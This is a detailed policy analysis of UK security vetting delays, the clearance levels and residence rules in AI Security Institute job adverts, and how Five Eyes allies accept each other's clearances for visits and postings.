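In December 2025 Dan Jarvis said that UKSV had "consistently met" its targets for every type of clearance since April 2024, according to Parallel Parliament. In an answer on 28 April 2026, he said it was still meeting them (Parallel Parliament, *Defence*, 2026).

MPs have asked for the underlying figures several times. In late 2025 they asked how many DV cases were waiting (Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025)) and how long the average case took (Parallel Parliament's *Vetting* (2025)). Jarvis gave nearly the same reply as he had to the question about the 95-day share, and said that the government did not otherwise comment on security matters. In April 2026 he justified this by saying that detailed data could give "insights into the operational thresholds of our security safeguards".

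He also described this silence as the practice of successive administrations, which is only partly right. The previous government refused to give average times or the number of people waiting, but it published the share of cases completed within 95 days, to two decimal places, as late as early 2024. The auditors had published monthly averages the year before. There may be a good reason to withhold the total number of cases, which could indicate how fast secret work is expanding, but it is harder to see what a hostile intelligence service would learn from the percentage completed within 95 days.

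Australia, another Five Eyes member, is more open. Its government vetting agency publishes processing times by clearance level. Those times are a poor guide to British ones, because the two countries have different levels and checks and Australia counts in business days. But their publication shows that a close intelligence partner considers such information safe to release.

The target that UKSV is meeting is probably still 95 days. ONR cited the full target, 85% within 95 days, in May 2024. In November 2025 Jarvis said that UKSV was meeting its targets "as set out in the PAC report", according to Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). He presumably meant the Public Accounts Committee's 2023 report, when the target was 95 days. When an MP asked him specifically about 95 days that month, he did not correct the number.

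None of this is conclusive, because Jarvis also says that UKSV and its customers regularly review the targets, and they have loosened them before. In April 2022 UKSV more than doubled the time allowed for renewals and lowered the pass mark for priority cases, and its record on priority cases improved straight away. If the targets were loosened again, a minister could still truthfully say that UKSV was meeting its "agreed" targets.

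### Barrow, and whether a backlog remains

On 23 October 2025 the MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, told the Commons that some of her constituents had lost job offers at the shipyard because of "significant delays" in getting clearance, according to Westminster Brief's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). Jarvis replied that UKSV was processing clearances within the agreed times and working to automate more of the process.

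Both of them could be right. The MP did not say how many people had lost offers or which clearance they needed, and many shipyard jobs may need SC rather than DV. Some of her constituents could have been among the 15% whom the target does not cover, or have spent weeks in stages that UKSV's net count excludes. An employer deciding whether to withdraw an offer after four months would still count those weeks. Some of the delay may also have come from other checks. Dreghorn told MPs in 2023 that airlines had blamed UKSV for staff shortages when some of the recruits were waiting for checks on their right to work, and that one airline had publicly apologised. No published evidence shows whether the same thing happened in Barrow.

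A large number of people waiting would not prove that there is a national backlog. UKSV could have 4,700 cases in hand without a backlog if demand is still close to 17,900 a year, or about 5,600 if demand has grown by a fifth.

A backlog on the scale of 2022 is unlikely if the target is still 85% within 95 days and ministers are right that UKSV meets it. At the old level of demand, UKSV could finish no more than about 2,700 late cases a year and still meet the target. Clearing 9,900 overdue cases would therefore take more than three and a half years, and people stuck for that long would probably have complained publicly. A smaller backlog of one or two thousand cases could easily exist without showing up in ministers' statements. So could a group of difficult, unfinished cases, since a case does not affect the percentage until UKSV closes it.

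The chemist's employer can reasonably plan for about three months of UKSV's own work, plus the time her referees and other agencies take. It should also plan for the possibility that she is in the slow minority, because no public figure shows how long those people wait. The Fulford review could produce one, although speed is not its main subject.

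## Which AI Security Institute posts need clearance, and who can fill them

The chemist faces a wait of about three months because her post needs developed vetting (DV). Many of her future colleagues won't face that wait, because AISI hires some researchers on a baseline check alone and asks others only for Security Check (SC) clearance. For candidates who have spent their careers abroad, how long they have lived in Britain matters much more than the speed of vetting.

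### What AISI asks for in its adverts

The department responsible for a post decides which clearance it needs, according to *National security vetting*, the official guide to the levels. In its standard text, AISI asks for the baseline check (BPSS) and strongly prefers people who could pass a CTC. It says it will state any higher requirement in the advert.

*Misuse Red Team*, an AI Security Institute (AISI) advert for researchers who attack the safeguards that should stop models from helping with dangerous requests, added no clearance requirement. Neither did *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, a standing invitation to people who see no suitable vacancy. AISI may add a requirement once it has a particular post in mind, so some of the cyber team's work could still be classified. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an advert for a post on the same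 team, required SC clearance. That team works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, and with US government partners. AISI also required SC clearance in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security*, an advert for an engineer to protect its own systems.

The clearance requirements for two research teams that work closely with the rest of government fall in between. AISI preferred SC for a team that studies how people could lose control of AI agents, and warned that DV might follow (*Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*). For a team that briefs senior officials on where AI is heading, it required SC and a willingness to undergo DV (*Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*).

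AISI sets its strictest clearance terms for its chemical and biological ("chem-bio") team. It requires SC and may ask for DV for two posts, *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* and *Senior Software Engineer, Chem-Bio*. The programme manager arranges joint work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and works out what access the team needs to classified computers. For *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* and *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, AISI made the appointment conditional on SC and also required DV. *Research Scientist*, a 2025 chem-bio advert, made the appointment conditional on DV, as *Expression of Interest- Chem Bio* does now. When AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute, it also required DV for the person who would lead its work on specialised biology and chemistry models.

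| Clearance | Post | Date of advert | Residence or nationality terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline check; CTC eligibility preferred | Misuse red team researcher | Closed 30 September 2026 | Possibly any nationality |
| Baseline check; CTC eligibility preferred | Cyber team, expression of interest | Open in November 2026 | Possibly any nationality |
| SC preferred; DV possible | Agentic risk researcher | Closed 8 March 2026 | 2 years for SC, around 5 for DV |
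| SC | Security engineer | Closed 19 July 2026 | Normally the past 5 years |
| SC | Cyber programme manager | Closed 30 August 2026 | Normally the past 5 years |
| SC; DV possible | Strategic awareness researcher | 2025 | At least 2 years for SC |
| SC; DV possible | Chem-bio programme manager | Closed 19 July 2026 | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| SC; DV possible | Chem-bio software engineer | On the job board in October 2026 | UK nationals only; 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
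| SC for appointment, DV also required | Virologist | Closed 6 September 2026 | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| SC for appointment, DV also required | Biological models researcher | Closed 6 September 2026 | 5 years for SC, around 10 for DV |
| DV | Lead for specialised models | Early 2025 | UK nationals only |
| DV | Chem-bio research scientist | 2025 | Largely UK nationals |
| DV | Chem-bio team, expression of interest | Open in November 2026 | 5 of the last 10 years, with 12 months unbroken |

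These thirteen adverts are only a sample. Seven are for the chem-bio team, so the sample probably makes DV look more common at AISI than it is. It also leaves out staff already in post and people on loan from other bodies.

Even so, AISI mentions DV in all seven chem-bio adverts and in none of the four for red-teaming, cyber and security engineering. The most likely reason is that cyber testers can do much of their work on "cyber ranges", practice networks they build themselves and fill with flaws they choose. Chemists have no equivalent, because an accurate question about the missing step in making a nerve agent is sensitive however they arrive at it.

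### Nationality and residence

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in Britain. Beaumont (2025) wrote as AISI's director in *Our 2025 year in review* that its experts came from around the world.

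A few posts are closed to foreigners. AISI considers only British citizens, including dual nationals, for the chem-bio software engineer post. UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, updated in October 2025, describes reserved posts as relatively few. AISI wrote in its 2025 chem-bio advert that developed vetting was "largely restricted to UK nationals", but did not repeat this in its later adverts for a virologist and a biological models researcher.

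The application forms for those two posts ask whether the candidate is a citizen of a Five Eyes country. AISI does not explain why, but it may well have release markings in mind. If so, AISI could hire and clear a French virologist who still could not use some of the material her job involves.

Residence rules exist because vetting officers need British records to check, and someone who arrived last year has few. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2017) gives a range of 3 to 10 years of UK residence, depending on the clearance level. It adds that a lack of UK residence is not necessarily a bar, but decision-makers must consider what they can check and whether the result gives enough assurance. The government's 2024 guide to clearance levels still refers readers to this policy.

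AISI has published different residence periods for the same clearances. According to its careers page, CTC and SC usually need two or more years of recent residence, and DV ten or more. In its adverts, AISI asked for two years for SC until March 2026 and has normally asked for five since July. For DV, it asked for around five years in March and around ten in the summer. In a standing invitation still open in November, the chem-bio team asks for five of the last ten years. AISI's figures for CTC, the lowest clearance, also differ from the Cabinet Office's. In *Civil Servants*, a ministerial answer to an MP, Oppong-Asare (2025) gave three years as the recommended residence.

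AISI may have tightened its rule for SC and relaxed the one for DV, or different recruiters may have copied different guidance. The figures seem to be rules of thumb, since they come with words such as "usually" and "normally". There is no public record of how often AISI sponsors someone who falls short of them. The inconsistency could deter applicants, because a biologist with six years in Britain who reads the careers page will conclude that she cannot get DV, although she meets the chem-bio team's terms.

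### Three candidates

Suppose the chemist has lived in Britain all her life. She meets every version of the residence rule, and as a British citizen she is also eligible for the reserved posts. Her only obstacle is processing time, and how long she waits to start depends on the terms AISI offers. If her appointment is conditional on DV, she waits for the whole process, which has a target of 95 days. If she gets the same terms as the virologist, she can start once she has SC and go through DV while she works. The target for SC was 25 days at the time of the 2023 audit, so these terms could bring her start date forward by about 70 days.

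It also moves some of the risk onto her. AISI makes continued employment conditional on getting every clearance the post needs, so she could leave a university job, start work with SC and then lose the new post if UKSV recommends against DV. A cautious candidate might prefer to wait for the DV decision before starting.

AISI's misuse red team could now hire a French software engineer who has worked in London for four years. He has lived in Britain long enough for a CTC on any of the published figures. He would have qualified for SC on the terms AISI used in March, but he is a year short of the five it now normally asks for. For DV, he is one year short of the chem-bio team's requirement and six years short of the one on the careers page. He cannot take the chem-bio software engineer's job unless he becomes British.

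Residence is clearly his obstacle, so faster vetting would help the chemist but not him. Even if UKSV decided every case overnight, he would still have to wait one to six years for DV unless AISI and UKSV made an exception.

The rules are hardest to apply to a British researcher who has just returned from four years at an AI company in San Francisco. He has spent six of the last ten years in Britain, so he meets the chem-bio team's terms for DV. But he has not lived in Britain throughout the past five years, or even the past two, so he fails both versions of the rule for SC. Under a literal reading of the rules, he qualifies for DV, the higher clearance, now but must wait two to five years to qualify for SC.

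That result was surely unintended. He should ask AISI to put his case to UKSV, because the policy lets decision-makers consider what they can check, and American records and referees are easier to reach than those in many countries. UKSV pays most attention to connections with states that have a difficult relationship with Britain. If AISI agrees to sponsor him, the remaining obstacle is processing time. He will probably wait longer than the chemist, because he has to document his time abroad for the baseline check and UKSV may have to chase referees eight time zones away. Much of that delay may not appear in UKSV's net figures.

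### How a wait compares with the pace of AI

In the AI industry, recruits normally start work one week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help competing for these recruits. They devised "Class Approvals", which let AISI appoint a limited number of specialists without the usual open competition, provided that it interviews them properly and reports on how it uses the power. The Commission later raised the limit. Class Approvals shorten the selection stage but don't reduce the wait for vetting.

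AI companies also release new models quickly. If one company releases four models in seven weeks, it averages one every 12 to 16 days, depending on whether one divides the seven weeks by the four releases or by the three gaps between them. At that rate, it would release six to eight models during a 95-day wait and eleven to fifteen during a 180-day wait.

The damage is smaller than those numbers suggest. Few companies could keep up that pace for half a year, and some of the releases would be variants that need little new testing. The chemist's cleared colleagues can also test models while she waits. AISI still loses her contribution to those tests, and that loss matters most when a team is new or nobody else can mark the answers.

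The loss also depends on how long she stays. A 95-day wait is about 4% of the seven years before her DV comes up for renewal. But some specialists come to government for a fixed period. If she came for two years and could do nothing useful until she had DV, a 95-day wait would take up 13% of her time and a 180-day wait about 25%.

### Working while vetting continues

AISI can save a little time before vetting begins. The *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (2024) requires an employer to check a recruit's identity and right to work before submitting the vetting application, but allows it to finish the criminal record and employment history checks afterwards. A sponsor can also use one of its priority places.

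Beyond that, AISI has three main options, each with a drawback. The simplest is for the recruit to start on unclassified work. Cabinet Office policy allows conditional appointments before vetting is complete, subject to a risk assessment. The chemist could write practice questions from published chemistry, or check whether a model's plausible answers would work in a laboratory. With only the baseline check, she could in exceptional cases see SECRET material under supervision, if her security team authorised it in writing. With SC, she would need supervision only for TOP SECRET material.

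Supervision takes up a cleared colleague's time, however, and it is not enough for TOP SECRET codeword material, which officials restrict to named groups of readers. Seeing that material even once requires DV. If UKSV recommends against a recruit after five months, AISI will have trained someone who cannot do the job it hired her for. AISI would also have to change the terms of any post where appointment depends on DV.

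Borrowing people who already hold clearances avoids most of this wait. NCSC and the government's defence science agencies already work closely with AISI, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, and AISI's adverts mention secondments as a way to join. A Dstl chemist on loan could mark secret answers within days if both employers agreed and AISI had a suitable room. AISI has also recruited a former GCHQ AI chief, Adam Beaumont, as interim director in place of Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. He will almost certainly have held DV already.

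The lending body loses a specialist who is scarce there too. Borrowed staff may also be expert in nerve agents but know little about getting the best performance out of a language model. Other employers want the same people. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, required DV eligibility for a security research post. Government policy is that applicants should not normally need an existing clearance. AISI promises to sponsor people without one, but still lists SC or DV among the things strong chem-bio candidates may have.

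AISI can also divide the work by clearance. The French engineer could build the software that runs a test and try it on harmless questions. A cleared colleague would then load the secret questions on an approved system, run the test and mark the answers. This arrangement suits foreign researchers best, because they may go without clearance for years.

This division of work is less effective when something goes wrong. If the model gives strange answers to the secret questions, the engineer who knows the software cannot look at them, and the chemist who can may not know how to fix the software. Everyone else may also have to wait for the few people with clearance. The division also depends on the computer system that enforces it. An engineer who maintains the shared platform might be able to reach the secret questions even if nobody has asked him to read them. That may be why AISI requires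 SC for the chem-bio software engineer, who would work on infrastructure that the whole team depends on. Government guidance applies SC to people who could indirectly do the same damage as someone with access to secrets.

The best arrangement for a British recruit is probably the one AISI offered the virologist, with SC first and DV during the early months of the job. It lets her start work soonest and limits how long she needs supervision. For the French engineer, a permanent division of work is better, provided AISI keeps the secret material on a separate system. Borrowing staff is better kept for urgent tests, because lenders will tire of it if AISI uses it to fill ordinary vacancies.

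### Pay, vacancies and lost recruits

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says its funding is £66 million a year. There do not seem to be public figures for how many of its 100 or more technical staff hold each clearance or leave each year. Its job board had eight listings in October 2026, at least four of which were only expressions of interest, including one for a research director. By November its careers page showed no open technical roles. AISI may have filled its posts, or it may have paused hiring while it moves to the Cabinet Office. The number of adverts also does not show how many people are waiting for clearance.

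The institute's leadership has changed. Beaumont took over in 2025, and by the end of November 2026 de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) were writing as its directors in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute's careers page lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, although another page on its website still lists Irving as chief scientist. No evidence links these changes to vetting.

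Pay is at least as likely a reason for losing candidates. AISI offers between £65,000 and £145,000 for most technical posts, combining a civil service salary with a "technical allowance". The top figure has not changed since 2025, because the base salary within it has risen from £68,770 to £76,475 and AISI has cut the allowance by the same amount. The main gain for a new recruit is about £2,200 a year in employer pension contributions. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted top technical people even though it pays less than private firms. AISI also advertises the same pay bands for red-team researchers with a baseline check as for chem-bio scientists who need DV, so candidates are offered no extra advertised pay for going through the intrusive interview and the wait.

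There is little testimony that AISI has lost recruits because of vetting. The closest is from Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, who said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that long, restrictive clearance processes can keep experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing their knowledge in classified settings. He did not name anyone who had turned down a job or left because of vetting, and he said rigid promotion rules and standardised interviews also make specialists harder to hire and keep.

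His complaint fits the French engineer better than the chemist. It concerns people who may already work for the government but cannot join discussions where their expertise would help. Vacancy and resignation figures would not show this problem, but AISI could measure it by counting how often a team had to leave out its best-qualified member for lack of clearance.

Some CAISI scientists may not need a clearance for their own jobs, because experts from other US agencies can join CAISI's classified testing. Before a joint test, AISI should therefore ask which of its American colleagues hold clearances and at what level. An AISI chemist, for example, might be able to discuss a secret question with a visiting Energy Department specialist but not with the CAISI scientist running the test.

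## How one Five Eyes country accepts another's clearance

Suppose the chemist now holds DV and AISI wants to send her to an American defence laboratory to mark a model's answers about nerve agents for a joint test. Her DV does not give her an American clearance, but US officials can rely on it for that visit or project if the British government sends them a security assurance.

People in the field often use "reciprocity" to mean that one country accepts another's clearance. They also use the term when one US agency accepts another's clearance, and when a country converts a foreign clearance into one of its own. US agencies must accept each other's clearances in most cases. The United States does not convert foreign clearances, though Australia comes close to doing so.

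### Acceptance between US agencies

Security Executive Agent Directive 7, *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2018), officially defines American reciprocity. It requires an executive agency to accept a background investigation or clearance decision that another authorised agency has made at the same or a higher level. The receiving agency has five business days to decide. Normally it may not ask for a new questionnaire, run new checks or reopen the old file.

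The exceptions are fairly wide. An agency can refuse a clearance if it has learned something new and worrying, if the last investigation is more than seven years old, or if the clearance is temporary, suspended or revoked. It can also refuse a clearance that another agency recorded "with an exception", which roughly means the other agency granted it despite a known problem or with conditions.

For visits, meetings and exchanges of information, a more generous rule requires an agency to accept any active clearance except a temporary one, however old the investigation and even if another agency recorded an exception. The rule does not cover people on loan or on a task force. That could affect CAISI, because experts from other agencies join its classified testing through the TRAINS Taskforce. An Energy Department chemist who comes for an afternoon is a visitor, but if she formally joins the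 taskforce, the ordinary rule and all its exceptions may apply. *Investigative Reciprocity*, from CAISI's parent, the US Department of Commerce, says an agency "may" accept a clearance where the directive says "shall", but this is probably loose drafting.

Even agencies of the same government have found it hard to accept each other's clearances. The Federation of American Scientists recalls a 2004 study by a Defense Department research centre that traced the reluctance to "turf and trust". The directive has not entirely removed that reluctance. According to *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, a paper from INSA, an association of intelligence agencies' contractors and partners, some agencies assess the same investigation twice, once for Top Secret and again for SCI. Others turn away cleared people whose reinvestigation is unfinished, even when nobody has found anything against them. INSA's members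 bear some of the cost of such delays, so they have a reason to stress them, but the paper's examples are specific.

The five-day limit does not apply to the British chemist's DV because UKSV is not an "authorised" agency under the directive. Only US law, a presidential order or a designation by US officials can give an agency that status.

### The supposed Five Eyes agreement

Two articles from ClearanceJobs, an American jobs site for people with security clearances, contradict each other on whether the Five Eyes partnership fills this gap. Lindy Kyzer, the site's director of content, wrote that no policy gives the holder of a British Top Secret clearance an equivalent American one. But *Australian Government Security Clearances for Five Eyes Alliance Reciprocity* describes reciprocal agreements under which the five countries accept each other's vetting. According to the article, the Five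 Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council (FIORC) oversees these agreements.

FIORC's *Charter of the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council* (2024) gives the council no role in granting, checking or recognising clearances, so the claim about it is wrong. The charter, which is not legally binding, mentions clearances only to require that the people who attend hold appropriate ones. The council's members are the watchdogs that scrutinise intelligence agencies, such as Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office and the inspector general of the US intelligence community. Under the charter, they exchange views, compare methods of oversight and look for reviews on which they might cooperate. They meet in person at least once a year and hold secure calls each quarter.

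The members agreed some amendments at a meeting in 2025. FIORC's summary of the meeting mentions changes to the council's structure and a rotating secretariat. IGIS, the Australian watchdog that belongs to the council, still describes the same advisory purposes.

The rest of the article's claim is half right. Allies do rely on each other's vetting when they share classified information, but mostly under agreements between pairs of countries, which leave the host to decide what a visitor may see. Kyzer is right that none of this gives a British official an American clearance.

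### The 1961 agreement between Britain and the United States

The agreement that matters most for the chemist is the General Security Agreement, which Britain and the United States concluded on 14 April 1961 to protect the classified information they exchange. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* recounts that the State Department released the text and a set of implementing procedures after a campaign group sued for documents about the Five Eyes.

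The clearest official statement of what the agreement means for individuals is in a diplomatic note about arms exports. The US State Department (2011) told the British Embassy that employees with British clearances could have access to classified American defence articles, including technical data, in accordance with the 1961 agreement. In effect, the US relies on British vetting. But the note permits access without guaranteeing it in any given case, and the two governments did not intend the note to be binding under international law.

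The protections in the 1961 agreement also apply outside the arms trade. A British-American science agreement, published by the UK government, applies them to classified information that the two countries share in scientific work. A test of an AI model is not obviously a defence article, and it is not public whether AISI and CAISI treat their tests as work under the science agreement or rely on the 1961 terms directly.

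The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020) lists general security agreements in force with eight countries, including Bulgaria and Japan, but none with the United States or any other Five Eyes country. Every entry links to a published treaty, so the list may omit agreements whose texts Britain had not published. The State Department's note is better evidence of whether Britain has such an agreement with the United States. The preamble to a defence trade treaty between the two countries, also published by the UK government, recognises the principles of the 1961 agreement.

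Agreements of this kind protect secrets that governments choose to share. Britain's new agreement with Hungary, published by the UK government (2026), expressly does not require either side to exchange anything. The 1961 agreement very probably works the same way, since American agencies have continued to use the NOFORN marking to keep documents from British readers.

### A British visit to an American site

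The most detailed public account of a visit is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Assurance Centre*, a guidance page updated in April 2026. The centre's International Visits Control Office handles visits by defence staff and contractors. Except at some sites, it does not normally process government employees visiting another government's sites. The chemist is a civil servant, so another office may handle her request. No public document describes that route, but the decisions are probably much the same. The Cabinet Office's *UK National Security Authority privacy notice* says that a Cabinet Office team also confirms clearances to foreign governments under security agreements.

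The published route requires an American host and a stated subject for the visit. If the visitor needs to see classified information, the form must name a contact in the US Defense Department. Without that contact, an American company hosting the visit needs an export licence or a similar approval. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so it would need a defence partner to bring the chemist in by this route.

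She fills in a request for visit and gives it to her own security officer, who confirms that her clearance is genuine and valid for the whole trip. A DV that expires during the trip could therefore delay the visit. She needs no new vetting. British policy treats DV as sufficient for an ally's TOP SECRET material, and the UK government's *Vetting process for accessing International Classified Information* (2021) tells employers to check for an existing clearance before they apply for another.

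The visits office completes the form and sends it to the British Embassy in Washington, which submits it through the US Defense Department's visit system. This submission is the security assurance, and it has to pass between governments because the host has no other way of knowing that a visitor's certificate is real. The form gives the level of the visitor's clearance, and the published procedure includes no step for sending the vetting file with it.

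American officials then approve or reject the visit. The British visits office receives no updates after it forwards a request, so the chemist has to ask her host about its progress. The office asks for requests for the United States at least 35 working days before the visit, 30 of them for the American system. Those seven weeks are about half of UKSV's 95-day target for DV, and they involve no vetting. A short-notice request needs 14 days. Later requests fail automatically unless the visit supports a critical operation and a senior member of the British defence staff in the United States backs it. The American system also closes for a period around New Year.

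AISI can avoid much of this delay by planning ahead. A recurring request covers any number of visits to named sites, on a named subject, for up to a year. But AISI cannot add a site later, so if the joint test moves to another laboratory, it has to submit a new request and wait again.

When the chemist arrives, she still needs a security briefing, and another for any SCI compartment the Americans open to her. Her approval does not cover other buildings or subjects, and release markings still apply.

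A second nationality could also limit her access. Under the British policy on classified exchanges, a dual national who is partly British can normally see an ally's classified material without the ally's prior approval, provided there is no conflict of loyalty. Under the same policy, access to TOP SECRET material is likely to be limited to people who hold only the nationality of one of the two countries. So if she were also French, she might hold DV and still not be allowed to see the most sensitive American material. Her French colleague, the software engineer, would usually need written American approval even for SECRET material.

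### Non-citizens who work for American employers

ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains that only US citizens can be eligible for access to classified information under Executive Order 12968. But the US government can give a foreigner a Limited Access Authorization, which looks like a way around the visit system. The terms are in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most US background investigations.

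The authorisation goes no higher than Secret, covers one programme or project, and ends when the project does. DCSA treats any access beyond that scope as a compromise of classified information. The employer first obtains a disclosure decision or an export licence. The employee then goes through a Tier 5 investigation, which Americans undergo for Top Secret but not for Secret.

It would not suit the chemist in any case, because the chemist would be representing AISI, which is part of the UK government. A US defence checklist reproduced by ATO Pathways reserves it for a foreigner who does not represent a foreign government and has a rare skill that is urgently needed, when no American who has or could get a clearance is available.

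It better fits the British researcher who worked in San Francisco. If he had stayed and joined a cleared American contractor, the contractor could have applied for him on these terms. Even then, he could not have read a classified document that Britain had given to the US government unless Britain agreed in writing.

### An American visit to a British site

For an American visitor the steps run in the opposite direction, and the British side asks for less notice.

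| | British visitor to a US site | American visitor to a British site |
|---|---|---|
| Who first confirms the clearance | The visitor's security officer | The visitor's security officer |
| Who passes on the assurance | The UK visits office, then the British Embassy in Washington | US security officials or the US Embassy in London |
| Normal notice | 35 working days | 20 working days, plus 5 for DCSA if the visitor is a contractor |
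| Short notice | 14 days | 10 working days |
| Longest approval for a single visit | 1 year | 3 years |
| Longest approval for repeated visits | 1 year | 1 year |

The 20-day figure is from the Ministry of Defence's current page. DCSA's *Instructions for United Kingdom (UK) Request for Visit (RFV) Form*, which are undated but seem to be older, allow the British 35 calendar days, or about 25 working days.

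The British visits office passes the request to the authority responsible for the site or the information. That authority considers whether the visit is justified and whether the clearance is high enough, and can list rooms and documents that are off limits. An approval letter then goes to the host's security officer. A three-year approval for a single visit would suit an American scientist on a long posting, such as one under the staff transfers the two institutes agreed to enable in 2024.

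The published route may not cover a CAISI scientist, the person AISI most wants to invite. DCSA's *FAQs — International Operations* restricts its service to contractors who work for the Defense Department, and a CAISI scientist is a Commerce Department employee. The Commerce Department presumably sends its own assurance. Either way, an American cleared to visit Britain still needs permission to disclose information. DCSA's *Outgoing International Visits* requires the contractor to obtain a separate written disclosure decision or an export licence before the trip.

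Britain also has to decide what to show the visiting CAISI scientist. Its policy on classified exchanges requires a real business need, a recipient who needs to know, the consent of whoever produced the information, and confidence that the other country can protect it. If the scientist holds only a Secret clearance, the chemist can show him suitable SECRET material but not her TOP SECRET files. If he has no clearance, AISI would usually have to wait for his own government to clear him, because under international agreements a person's home country normally does the vetting.

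### Recognition and transfer in Australia

Australia can go further than the United States. It also reserves clearances for its own citizens, but a government body that wants to employ a foreigner can waive the rule. If the person holds a current clearance from another Five Eyes country, the Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA) can then recognise it or transfer it into an Australian one.

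If an Australian department wanted to employ the chemist, it would have to show that it had an exceptional need for her and explain why it preferred her to other candidates. It would also assess the risk, and its head or chief security officer would have to approve the waiver. The vetting agency would contact Britain to confirm her DV only after that approval, and it could still refuse her.

The waiver covers one job for a limited period. Her employer would have to review it every year, and she could not take it to another post without a new risk assessment. She still could not see material marked for Australian eyes only unless the agency that wrote it agreed to change the marking or prepare a version she could read.

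Australia has a simpler arrangement for defence visitors. Its vetting agency can recognise a foreign clearance for up to 12 months if the visitor's country has a security agreement with Australia and confirms the clearance. The visitor does not receive an Australian clearance. The arrangement closely resembles the British and American visit systems.

Australia does not publish how long recognition takes or how many people have received it, so the time it saves is unknown. Recognition may well spare a specialist a second round of interviews, but the sponsor has to do a good deal of work first. An employer who needed the chemist for a three-week test would be better off with a visit.

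### Whether to recognise clearances more widely

The argument for wider recognition is that repeating checks takes time and gives governments little new information. UKSV has already interviewed the chemist, checked her debts and spoken to her referees. An American investigator who started again would have to ask the same people many of the same questions, and would rely on British records for most of the answers.

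Recognition would help most with long postings and with work at several sites. If the United States treated DV as it treats another agency's Top Secret clearance, the chemist could move between American laboratories without a new assurance for each one. The country would have to relax its citizenship rule to do that, as Australia has. The president could change the executive order, although other legal limits might remain.

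The gain would be small for a single joint test. AISI can already get a visit approved using her DV, and much of what may still stop her, such as NOFORN or a missing disclosure decision, does not depend on which country cleared her.

The argument against accepting each other's clearances is that each country would inherit the others' mistakes. A case from 2026 shows how that might happen. On 24 July Belgian authorities arrested a Canadian intern at NATO's military headquarters in Mons. Prosecutors accuse her of working for a third country and of belonging to a criminal organisation, according to *Spy charges against Canadian intern at NATO triggers ‘cascade of issues’* (Trinh, 2026). AsiaOne's *Arrested Canadian Nato intern suspected of spying for China, sources say* (2026) cites two people with knowledge of the case who said the Belgians suspect China. The charges are unproven.

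Canada's intelligence service and federal police had both vetted her. The foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, then granted the clearance, as the public safety minister confirmed to MPs in October. CityNews Vancouver's *Security screening mostly 'unimpeachable' but 'there are gaps'* (2026) reports that MPs asked how she had obtained it despite a fraud conviction in 2023. The minister replied that the officials who run each department make these decisions and can draw on information from the two agencies. Canada therefore had different people do the checks and make the decision, the same arrangement that caused trouble in the Mandelson case.

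There may have been other warnings. Canadian HR Reporter's *NATO intern worked across multiple federal departments* (2026) traced her government work to 2017. Security analysts told Trinh and Hanes (*Retracing the steps of the alleged NATO spy in Canada*, 2026) that her work history and online activity should have prompted closer scrutiny. It is not public whether the ministry knew about the conviction and accepted the risk or never learned of it.

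If the charges are true, NATO was harmed by accepting a Canadian clearance. That doesn't show that NATO should have vetted her again. If each round of vetting missed one unsuitable person in ten, two rounds would miss only one in a hundred if the misses were unrelated. But they are closely related, because a second investigator has to ask the first country for its records. A Belgian investigator could easily have missed a fraud conviction that Canada overlooked in its own files.

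A second vetting would also be slow. Roger Hilton, an analyst at the think tank GLOBSEC, told Trinh that his basic NATO clearance took more than six months. He also asked whether NATO would now screen interns again after Canada had approved them, and whether allies could still trust Canadian vetting. One arrest is not enough to judge whether they can, because there are no public statistics on how often any of the five countries clears someone it should not.

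NATO's own security staff noticed her behaviour and reported it, which led to her arrest. The case is a reason for hosts to monitor the people they admit, and for tying recognition to one job and reviewing it every year, as Australia does. It is also a reason not to create a permanent clearance that a holder could carry from one ally to another with nobody in the host country responsible for the risk.

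The case also shows the value of passing on more information. Bronskill (2026) reports in *National security screening system can be strengthened, senior adviser to Carney says* that David Morrison, an adviser to Canada's prime minister, has proposed a single registry of clearances so that departments can find what others already know. US agencies already have shared databases, and Directive 7 requires them to record unresolved issues there. A US agency considering someone from another agency can therefore see any exception attached to that person's clearance. It would probably not learn the same about a British visitor. In February 2025, an assurance that Peter Mandelson held DV would have been accurate but would have left the Americans unaware that his vetting officer had recommended denial.

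Sending whole vetting files abroad would be a mistake. UKSV depends on people admitting things they are ashamed of, and they would admit less if they thought a foreign government might read their answers. It would be better to keep recognition limited to a stated job or project, and to include in each assurance any conditions on the clearance that affect the work. If the chemist may not handle work on a country where her parents live, her American host needs to know about that restriction, but can enforce it without being told the reason.

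## Clearance arrangements in nuclear weapons work and AUKUS

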